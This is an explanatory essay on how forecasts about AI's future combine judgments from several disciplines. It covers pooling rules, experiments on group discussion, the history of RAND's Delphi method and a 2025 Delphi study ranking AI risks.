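# Combining judgments from different disciplines about the future of AI

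## Why forecasts about AI need several disciplines, and what combining them can mean

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) cover questions such as when machines will be able to do most human work, how that will affect wages and growth, and whether the technology could end in catastrophe. Computer scientists, economists, security scholars, psychologists and professional forecasters make them. No one is an expert in everything such a forecast depends on, so researchers have tried to combine what people from different fields know. Some have run surveys in several rounds or set up long debates between people who disagree. Others have built models with components from several sciences or asked members of several professions the same questions.

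### A forecast about jobs in 2050

The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. In the United States, it was 62.6% at the start of 2025. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups what the rate would be in 2050, and the median forecast among economists was 58.3%. A forecast like this depends on four separate judgments, which the forecaster may not make consciously.

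Economists need some idea of what AI will be able to do, which is a question for computer scientists. They write benchmarks (sets of tasks that track the limits of AI systems over time) and survey one another about what will come next. Forecasts vary a lot with the method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, as of early 2026, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power put artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, in the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts had a median of 2047 for a similar milestone, and the survey a year earlier had a median of 2060.

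AI's effects also depend on how quickly people adopt it. An AI system that can do a paralegal's work won't replace any paralegals until law firms buy it and trust it, and estimating how long that will take calls for economists of innovation and historians of technology. Many of the economists who responded to Karger and colleagues pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which they said took decades after their invention to have any visible effect on productivity.

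Labour and growth economists study how demand for human work would change if firms adopt AI. Their theory does not give a definite answer, partly because automating some tasks often raises the value of the tasks that people still do.

Forecasts also need political science, international relations and security studies, because governments will react to AI. The median economist expected a basic income of $1,000 a month to lower the participation rate in 2030 by two percentage points, and a federal job guarantee to raise it by one or two. The same group's forecasts for 2030 differed by only 2.2 points between slow and rapid AI progress. On these figures, a single law could affect employment in the short run about as much as the whole range of AI progress the economists considered. A labour economist has no particular insight into whether Congress will pass such a law, and even less into whether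 two rival powers will agree to slow AI down.

Some forecasts write part of this chain as a multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9%) by the effect on productivity in those tasks (175.1%) and by labour's share of costs (57%), which gives productivity growth of about 20% over ten years. Because errors in these figures also multiply, the result could be anywhere from 5% to 80% if the first two could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The calculation also holds the economy's mix of tasks fixed and has no term for governments.

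The links depend on one another, so each field can't simply estimate its own and pass the result along. Many participants told Karger and colleagues that rapid AI progress would make governments more likely to adopt measures such as a basic income, which would in turn change employment. Conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated event or scenario has occurred, partly address this problem. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median economist put participation in 2050 at 55.0%. An economist making that forecast doesn't have to estimate how likely rapid AI progress is, but still has to consider how governments would respond to it.

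### Four meanings of integration

Risk analysts usually divide the ways of combining expert judgment into two categories. *This Is What We Don't Know*, a paper on risk assessment, describes mathematical aggregation as collecting separate judgments and applying a formula to them. In behavioural aggregation, the experts themselves have to arrive at one judgment. Work on AI needs two more categories, because some of the most ambitious projects combine models or vocabularies instead of the experts' opinions.

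Pooling means turning several people's probabilities or estimates into one number by a fixed rule. It succeeds if the pooled number is more accurate than the typical individual's, and there is decent evidence that it often is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions with known answers, and finds that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. Nobody can run that check on forecasts of employment in 2050 for decades, and if humans go extinct, nobody will be left to run it on forecasts of extinction.

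Discussion, by contrast, is meant to change people's minds by letting them hear what others know. One European food-safety panel, whose procedure appears in *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7*, told its experts to ask what a rational impartial observer would conclude after seeing the evidence and hearing the argument. Consensus did not mean averaging their judgments or reaching a compromise in which some deferred to others. By this demanding standard, convergence alone is poor evidence of success, since people also converge on the view of whoever is most senior or most stubborn. A discussion succeeds if people change their minds for good reasons and end up closer to the truth. One that changes nobody's mind can still be worthwhile if the participants can then say exactly where they disagree.

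A third approach links models, so that the output of one discipline's model is the input of another's. Climate economists have long linked models of emissions, temperature and economic damage in this way, and GATE, a model of AI and economic growth, is based on their approach. The linked model should show effects that none of its parts shows alone, such as feedback between growth and investment in AI. Experts in each field should also still consider their own part sound, which is harder than it may seem because a modeller has to simplify each part to fit. Linking models does not remove the need for pooling. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on medical statistics, points out that a larger model often needs a single distribution as its input, so somebody has to merge the experts' views first.

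Finally, fields can build a shared language or measure. Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for AI in 2030, slow, moderate and rapid, and counted a capability as achieved only if AI could match people on both cost and reliability. An economist can forecast wages under the rapid scenario without having a view about neural networks. This approach succeeds if people with different theories work together on a common problem, even if they never agree. The danger is that they only seem to be talking about the same thing. Karger and colleagues concede that two people considering the rapid scenario may have pictured different mixes of clever software and capable robots.

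A group can achieve one of these aims without another. A pooled forecast can be accurate even if none of its contributors learned anything, and an excellent discussion may not produce a number that a minister could use.

### Domain experts and superforecasters

Many of these projects bring together domain experts and superforecasters. A domain expert is a specialist in the subject of the forecast, such as an AI researcher or an economist who studies automation. A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run world events. Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran in the 2010s. Most of the rest earned it by doing very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

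The argument for pairing domain experts with superforecasters is that each group has something the other lacks. Domain experts understand the technology, but few have a public record of predictions that can be scored, and people who chose careers in AI may have believed from the start that it would be important. Superforecasters have such a record, but they earned it on questions about events such as elections and wars, which were resolved soon enough to be scored. It is unclear how far that skill carries over to a technology with few precedents.

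The available evidence doesn't clearly favour either group. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate overall on the 38 questions from 2022, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern over a later 18-month period. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still expected it to be slower than it was. These results favour specialists for forecasting AI capabilities, but they provide little evidence about which group better forecasts developments that depend on firms and parliaments.

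Skilled generalist forecasting is also becoming easier to obtain. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. A chain of judgments about AI consists mostly of conditional forecasts.

### Three pooling rules and one example

Three rules do most of the work in this literature.

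- The mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of people.
- The median is the middle value once they stand in order. With an even number of people it is usually the midpoint of the two middle values.
- The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). It then multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n people, and converts the result back into a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an equivalent description, which is to average the logarithms of the odds. One can read this as averaging the strength of the experts' evidence, an interpretation that *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) sets out.

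When everyone says something between 10% and 90%, the choice seldom matters much. With small probabilities it matters a great deal. In 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, and by the end the two groups' median probabilities that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. (The study counted as an existential catastrophe either human extinction or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years.)

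The mean of the two figures is (20% + 0.12%)/2, or about 10%. With only two numbers, the median is the same. To take the geometric mean of odds, we first convert 20% to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.12% to odds of about 0.0012. Their product is about 0.0003, and its square root is about 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 1.7%. Two reasonable rules therefore give results that differ by a factor of about six from the same inputs.

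The rules also react differently when the inputs change. Each group had eleven members. Suppose, for simplicity, that every member gave exactly the group's figure:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 people at 20%, 11 at 0.12% | 10% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 10 people at 20%, 12 at 0.12% | 9.2% | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| 11 people at 20%, 11 at 0.012% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |

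In the second row, one person has changed sides, and the median has fallen from 10% to 0.12%. A single extreme answer usually has little effect on the median, but in a group with two camps the median mostly depends on which camp is larger, and that depends on whom the organisers invited. In the third row, the sceptics have become ten times more confident. The mean barely changes, while the geometric mean of odds falls by about two thirds.

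*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right rule depends on why the forecasts differ, and works out the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability. The mean is correct if one of several alternative accounts holds and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that argues for the mean, starts from such a case: one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the listener has no idea whom to trust. The mean then depends on the weight given to each account. Someone who gives the worried group one chance in ten of being right, rather than one in two, should say 2.1%.

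The geometric mean of odds is correct when, for example, both people are reporting the same evidence. That is hard to believe here, because two people who started from the same assumptions and read the same evidence correctly would not end up more than 160 times apart. Tammet and colleagues show that if the two groups had started from even odds and then seen entirely independent evidence, it would be right to multiply their odds without taking the root. That gives 0.03%, which is lower than either group's own figure because each would have separate reasons for thinking the event unlikely. The defensible answers therefore range from 0.03% to 10%, and choosing between them requires information about the forecasters' evidence and starting assumptions that their forecasts don't include.

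Neither 10% nor 1.7% matches the typical view in either camp. The first is about 80 times the typical sceptic's estimate and half the typical worried participant's. The second is 14 times the sceptic's estimate and a twelfth of the worried participant's. Someone torn between the camps might reasonably adopt such a figure. But the size of each camp is a weak basis for deciding how much weight to give its forecast because, as *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* cautions, the share of experts who hold an opinion need not match its chance of being correct. Averaging also hides how far apart informed people ended up, which is the most interesting thing about the two forecasts.

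Still, an average takes almost no work. Anyone with a spreadsheet can compute one from guesses that participants email in, even if they have never met. A panel, a debate or a linked model can take months of skilled people's time, so each should be judged by what it adds beyond that average.

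## Experiments on when discussion improves a group's estimate

Psychologists can test whether discussion improves on a plain average by asking questions with known answers. They collect everyone's estimate of, say, the length of a border, let people communicate, collect the estimates again, and check whether the average has moved closer to the truth. It has in some experiments but not in others, and simple arithmetic explains much of the apparent contradiction.

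### Why variety matters

Suppose three people give estimates of 10, 20 and 60, and the true value is 40. Their mean is 30, so the group is off by 10 and its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, which average 566.7. The variance of the estimates (their average squared distance from the group's mean) is (400 + 100 + 900)/3 = 466.7. The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance, or 566.7 − 466.7 = 100.

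The same is true of any set of estimates xᵢ with mean m and true value t:

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The proof is to write each person's error as (xᵢ − m) + (m − t), square it, and average over the group. The cross term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The group's squared error therefore cannot exceed the average squared error of its members, and a fall in variance raises the group's squared error as much as an equal rise in that average would.

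Now suppose the person who said 60 listens to the others and switches to 20. That estimate is 20 too low instead of 20 too high, so the average individual squared error is still 566.7. But the variance has fallen to 22.2 and the mean to 16.7, and the group's squared error has risen from 100 to 544 because a high estimate no longer offsets the two low ones.

Convergence isn't always harmful. If all three people had moved to 30, the average individual error would have fallen by as much as the variance, leaving the group as accurate as before. If all three had moved to 20, the average individual error would have fallen from 566.7 to 400, but the group's error would have quadrupled. So evidence that discussion made individuals more accurate doesn't show that it made the group more accurate.

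### Exchanging numbers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested a very mild form of influence. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, sat each student in an isolated cubicle, and asked six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, students saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's answers on another two, and nothing on the other two. The researchers paid students for accuracy in every round, but not for agreeing.

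When students in groups of twelve could see one another's answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of their range of estimates.

"Undermine" is still too strong a word for what happened to accuracy. If variance falls and the group's error does not rise, the identity implies that individuals became more accurate on average. Becker (2018) notes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this, and argues that the experiment was too small to detect the expected improvement in the group's estimate.

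Becker ran a larger experiment with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, published in 2017. They put 1,040 people into online networks of 40, while another 320 worked alone. Participants in the networks estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, saw the average answer of their neighbours, and revised their estimates twice. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of neighbours, while in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else.

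In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, average individual error by 23%, and the error of the group's mean by 10%. People without contact improved individually by only 3%, and their groups did not improve significantly. If everyone had listened to everyone else equally, the group's mean would not have changed. It moved towards the truth because people whose first estimates were accurate revised them less, so the others' estimates moved towards theirs.

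In the networks with a central person, estimates lost just as much variety, but accuracy did not reliably improve. The group's mean moved toward the central person's first estimate, and how far it moved had a correlation of 0.92 with how far that estimate had been from the mean. Groups were about as likely to become less accurate as more accurate.

### Letting people talk

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that the problem in Zurich was that students saw numbers without reasons. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions, collected independent estimates, and then gave groups of 8 to 10 people 90 seconds to discuss each question in an online chat. After discussion, individual estimates were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions. Students who answered twice on their own did not improve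 on any.

That result concerns individuals, and the groups did less well. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) reanalysed the same chats in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* and found that the group's mean had improved in only 55% of cases, which could easily be chance. They then ran an experiment with 4,000 people in 200 groups of 20. Half of the groups chatted for three minutes, and the other half only exchanged numbers. The mean improved in 54% of the chat groups and 45% of the others, and neither figure was clearly different from 50%.

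The effect of chat varied, however, with where a group's members had started. Chat improved the mean in 69% of groups in which most members had started on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, but in only 40% of groups in which most had started on the wrong side. Becker and colleagues explain this by unequal influence. Some people have much more influence in a chat than others, and if their influence is unrelated to their accuracy, the group in effect moves towards a randomly chosen member. In the example with estimates of 10, 20 and 60, only the person at 60 is on the same side of the mean as the truth, so a dominant speaker chosen at random would pull the group the wrong way two times out of three. Consistent with this explanation, groups were more likely to improve if their most talkative member had started on the right side, and talkative people were no more accurate than quiet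 ones.

A dominant speaker can even improve a group's estimate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that concentrated influence tended to improve the group's mean when first estimates had a long tail of very high values. A few extreme guesses distort the mean, and a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one of them. But a group can handle outliers more simply by using the median or geometric mean instead of relying on a dominant speaker. In Zurich, the arithmetic mean of the first guesses at Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, against a true figure of 184. The geometric mean was 132, and the median was 130.

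The most impressive result in favor of discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), in which 5,180 people at a live event answered eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, they answered all eight alone again. The average of four groups' agreed answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first answers. On the questions people had not discussed, answering a second time reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%.

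The gain came from combining several separate discussions. The agreed answers of one or two groups were no better than the average answer of five or ten independent people. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, which preserved variety in the crowd as a whole. After the discussions, the average answer of five people from five different groups was more accurate than the whole auditorium's average had been at the start.

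### Information that only one member holds

A group of specialists should be able to combine facts that no single member has all of, which averaging their estimates cannot do. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested this by having groups of four students choose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones. The other two each had four good points and four bad ones, and neutral items made up the rest of each profile.

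When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good points. Each of the four members had a different two, so together they knew all eight and only had to mention them. Just 18% of these groups chose A, and all of those included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons. People tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances of coming up. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows.

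Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, gave groups of three a similar choice between two professors. The groups spent more time discussing information all members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

### Polarization and confident speakers

Discussion often moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarization. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, one set of groups received information that made a weaker candidate look best, and their members' support for that candidate rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it. When everyone had the full information, support for the best candidate also rose, from 67% to 85%.

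A shift like this can be reasonable. Suppose there are seven good arguments for a conclusion and four against it, and each of three people knows all four against but only five of those in favour. Each leans slightly towards the conclusion. If they share what they know, each will have heard all seven and should be more convinced. But people who only repeat the arguments they have in common may also end up more convinced, without good reason, and an outsider who sees only their final opinions can't tell which happened.

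Confident speakers can also shift a group's estimate. Navajas and colleagues repeated their experiment in a laboratory with 100 people and asked how each group had reached agreement. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated sharing arguments highest, at an average of 7.7. Following whoever sounded most confident came second, at 6.0 to 6.9 depending on the question. Participants probably understated how much they deferred, since few people like to admit giving in to someone who sounded sure. Still, the groups in the auditorium did better than they would have by weighting first answers by confidence, so they can't simply have deferred.

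Gürçay and colleagues cite studies in which confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, which weakens the case for deferring to confident people. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that seeing other people's confidence can make predictions worse. The evidence on status is more indirect. The group followed the central person in Becker's networks, who had the reach of a senior figure but not the title. Becker and colleagues expect status to matter more in real organisations than among the anonymous strangers they studied, which seems right, though their experiment did not test it.

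### Teams that forecast real events

These experiments all used questions that somebody could already answer. The Good Judgment Project, a university team in the US intelligence tournament that produced the first superforecasters, tested teamwork on questions about the future. It randomly assigned people to forecast alone, to forecast alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25 (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

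They scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. These are the average scores in the first year for people who had received no training in probability, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

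| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In teams | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Teams did better, and the gap grew as the deadline approached and there was more news to share. Members who wrote more comments were somewhat more accurate. But team members were also taught how to explain forecasts and criticise one another constructively, and they could see their team's score on a leader board, so discussion may not account for the whole difference. The scores are also averages over individuals, so by the identity the gain in a pooled forecast could have been smaller.

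### What carries over to AI decades ahead

Talk seems to help most under four conditions:

- People write down their own estimates before they hear anyone else's.
- They know different things.
- They exchange reasons as well as numbers.
- They later find out how accurate they were.

Every panel on AI should collect private estimates before discussion, since this takes almost no effort. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* concludes that seeing other people's votes is harmful if members have not first voted independently, but useful otherwise. Even private estimates about AI are not very independent, because specialists read many of the same papers and often know each other's published forecasts. They may therefore share errors before discussion begins.

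Experts from different fields are invited because they know different things, which puts them in the same position as Stasser and Titus's students. An economist, a computer scientist and a security scholar will probably spend most of a meeting on what all three have read, such as the latest benchmark results, and the economist's knowledge of how firms reorganise may never come up. A chair can counter this by asking each person to begin with something the others are unlikely to know. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* raises the possibility that groups overlook less information when they believe their problem has a demonstrably correct answer, but nobody can demonstrate what wages will be in 2050.

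Exchanging reasons is easy to arrange, but its benefits are uncertain, because chat had no clear overall advantage over numbers alone in the experiment with 4,000 people. It may also work less well across disciplines. Anyone can follow an argument that estimates the height of the Eiffel Tower from the number of floors in an ordinary building, but a computer scientist can't easily check an economist's argument about labour demand, and may well judge the economist's confidence instead. If a panel has two equal camps, as in the 2023 project on existential risk, half of its members are on the same side of the mean as the truth, wherever the truth lies. On Becker and colleagues' account, letting one person dominate such a panel is therefore as likely to worsen its estimate as to improve it.

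Adding AI systems to the group won't automatically solve this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied judges who had to choose between two competing statements, and the title gives the main result. Stronger models may do better, but ten copies of one model would probably make many of the same mistakes and add little of the variety that makes averaging work.

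Forecasters get almost no feedback on long-range questions about AI. Questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 102 days on average, after which forecasters learned their scores. Forecasters answering a question about 2050 have no such scores to learn from, so their position is closer to that of the project's forecasters in the first week, when untrained teams in the first year scored only 0.02 better than people working alone. Becker's equal networks improved because accurate people held firm, which is less likely without feedback. In the later experiment with 4,000 people, exchanging numbers helped groups in which the accurate members held firm and hurt groups in which the inaccurate members did. People have some idea of whether they are good at guessing calories, but no one has received a score for a forecast of the economy 25 years after advanced AI. The most stubborn member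 of a panel may therefore be the one most committed to a view, rather than the most accurate.

Short-run questions about AI can provide some feedback. An easier precaution is to hold several discussions and average the results. An organiser with twenty experts could run four separate panels of five instead of one panel of twenty. Separate panels can't remove errors that the whole field shares, but if they reach very different answers, the organiser will know how much a single panel's answer would have depended on which experts were on it.

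## Delphi panels: from RAND to a 2025 study of AI risks

A Delphi study is a survey in several anonymous rounds, in which participants see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. As in a good discussion, participants commit to an estimate before learning why others disagree, but nobody can prevail by talking the most or being the most senior. The method is also cheap enough to use with hundreds of people in dozens of countries, as researchers did in 2025 to study the risks of AI.

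### Four rounds at RAND

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked largely for the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early experiment that aimed for the most reliable consensus a group of experts could provide. Seven specialists, four of them economists, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest answer was about twice the lowest.

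A Delphi study combines discussion with pooling. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three basic features of the method. Participants don't learn who gave which answer. The organisers control what participants hear between rounds, usually a statistical summary. The group's opinion is a statistic such as the median, so members never have to agree on a text.

In 1963 RAND began to apply the method to the next 50 years. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, collected answers from 82 people, including 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 12 economists, 9 social scientists and the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. About half were RAND staff or consultants. There were six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each answered four questionnaires, about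 two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs worked like this:

1. Members named inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer condensed their answers into 49 items.
2. For each item, members gave the probability that it would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person thought it had an even chance of existing, and then found the median and the quartiles (the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers).
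3. Gordon and Helmer announced a consensus on ten items and asked anyone who strongly disagreed to say why. They picked 17 of the remaining items, reported how far the panel agreed on each, and asked people with unusually early or late dates for their reasons.
4. Members saw the majority's view next to the minority's reasons, and gave a final date.

Opinions sometimes moved a long way. The median date for widely accepted drugs that change people's personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Across the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the range between the quartiles typically shrank to five eighths of its original width.

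Some of this convergence may have had little to do with good arguments. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, explains that organisers invite only people whose answers fall outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them. Changing a number takes less effort than defending it, so a busy expert has a reason to move towards the middle. The spread could also have narrowed partly because different people were answering. Only 15% of participants in the automation panel answered all four questionnaires, and 42% answered just one.

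### How the automation forecasts turned out

The automation panel estimated when 25 developments would happen. It was fairly accurate about a direct link between shops and banks for checking customers' credit, which it expected in the mid to late 1970s, about when electronic card checks began to spread. It expected the automation of office work and services to displace a quarter of the workforce at around the same time. American employment instead grew by more than 40% between 1964 and 1979, although "displace" is vague enough that someone could defend the forecast by counting everyone who had to change jobs. The panels also expected automatic translation to be helping worldwide communication by 1984, which was decades too early.

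Gordon and Helmer also asked the panel when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the third questionnaire, the median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. They then added a note that a machine would count as understanding the test if it could respond to printed questions. In the fourth questionnaire, the median was 1990, and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000. Gordon and Helmer presented this as an example of how clearer wording can produce agreement. But no machine could meet this standard in 2000, and general-purpose language models that could attempt such a test arrived around 2020. The panel's answers had become less accurate as they converged, because the middle half no longer included the early 2020s.

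RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reports that many of the 1964 forecasts came true, including those about artificial organs and oral contraceptives. Oral contraceptives are a weak example, because American doctors were already prescribing the pill in 1960. Scoring the whole set would be difficult, because Gordon and Helmer themselves thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) found that many past long-range forecasts were too imprecise to judge.

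The panel's views on unemployment have held up better, partly because they were less definite. Almost everyone considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while the majority thought that countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. Members then rated ten countermeasures, such as retraining and a shorter working week, for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood. The three ratings were highly correlated. This may be because governments are more likely to adopt good policies, or because members expected what they hoped for.

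The study did little to combine the six subjects. Its population panel expected growth to level off without famine. The science panel expected cheap synthetic protein within 40 years, but the automation panel doubted that the world would distribute its output fairly until later in the 21st century. Gordon and Helmer noticed that food might therefore exist without reaching the people who needed it, and wondered whether the population panel would have stayed so optimistic after another round or two. Participants received copies of the other panels' questionnaires, but the two organisers combined the forecasts themselves afterwards.

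### Sackman's attack and the experimental record

Ten years later, RAND published a severe criticism of the method it had invented. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi by the standards of social experiments and found it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman objected that researchers chose their "experts" in ways nobody could replicate, and that experts' answers often looked no different from those of laypeople. Sackman thought researchers should replace Delphi with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps when using it informally to generate ideas.

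Sackman was right that agreement at the end of a Delphi study does not validate it, because a group can converge without its average getting closer to the truth. But experiments on questions with known answers have been more favorable to the method. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) found that face-to-face discussion made group estimates less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback usually made them more accurate. In 1999 the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments published by then. Delphi groups did better than a plain average of independent answers in twelve studies, worse in two and about the same in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured ways of running a group.

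That record is respectable, but it comes from a simplified version of the method. Many of the experiments used students instead of specialists, asked general-knowledge questions, and gave participants only numbers, not reasons, between rounds. Delphi probably improves estimates the way Becker's equal networks did, where accurate people held firm. They are less likely to do so on a question about AI in ten or twenty years.

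### 272 experts and 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw charts of the group's answers and other people's anonymous comments, with summaries, and could change their own answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 participants (79%), so dropout is much less of a concern than it was at RAND.

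The study divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk they felt competent to judge, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they add cost-effective measures.

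Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. It was at least 5% for every risk. These are the figures for some of the risks that experts considered most serious, with the number of experts who said they knew the area:

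| Risk | Experts in the area | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Experts' estimate of the probability that it would cause a catastrophe fell by more than half with mitigation, while their estimate for power centralization fell by much less. Experts may think races are easier to stop, but Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Someone who pictured a treaty between the United States and China would expect a larger effect than someone who pictured voluntary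 safety standards.

The percentages are also means, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. If eight people say 5% and two say 80%, the mean is 20%, four times what most of the group estimated. The mean of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks may therefore be far from the typical expert's view.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In this study, "catastrophic" outcomes of AI include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a total surveillance state, and the collapse of democracy around the world, so the term covers much more than human extinction. These outcomes are not equally severe. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005, but few people would put it in the same category as a million deaths. US government agencies value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, preventing a million deaths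 is worth over $10 trillion, a hundred times the study's financial threshold.

Experts can also easily disagree about whether a loss has reached the threshold for catastrophe, because some might add up losses over several years while others count only single events. One participant argued that, even with mitigation, it would be hard to keep losses from discrimination by AI systems below $20 billion a year, which would add up to the threshold of $100 billion in five years. The scale also has a gap, because Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test but left the upper limit of the level below at $10 billion. A loss of $50 billion therefore belongs to neither level.

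The results are therefore not directly comparable with forecasts of extinction. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is close to the 20% that the worried group gave in the 2023 project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, but the 20% was for extinction or a comparable collapse by 2100. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the probability of a catastrophe killing at least 800 million people at between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. These figures don't contradict the Delphi study's, because they describe very different events.

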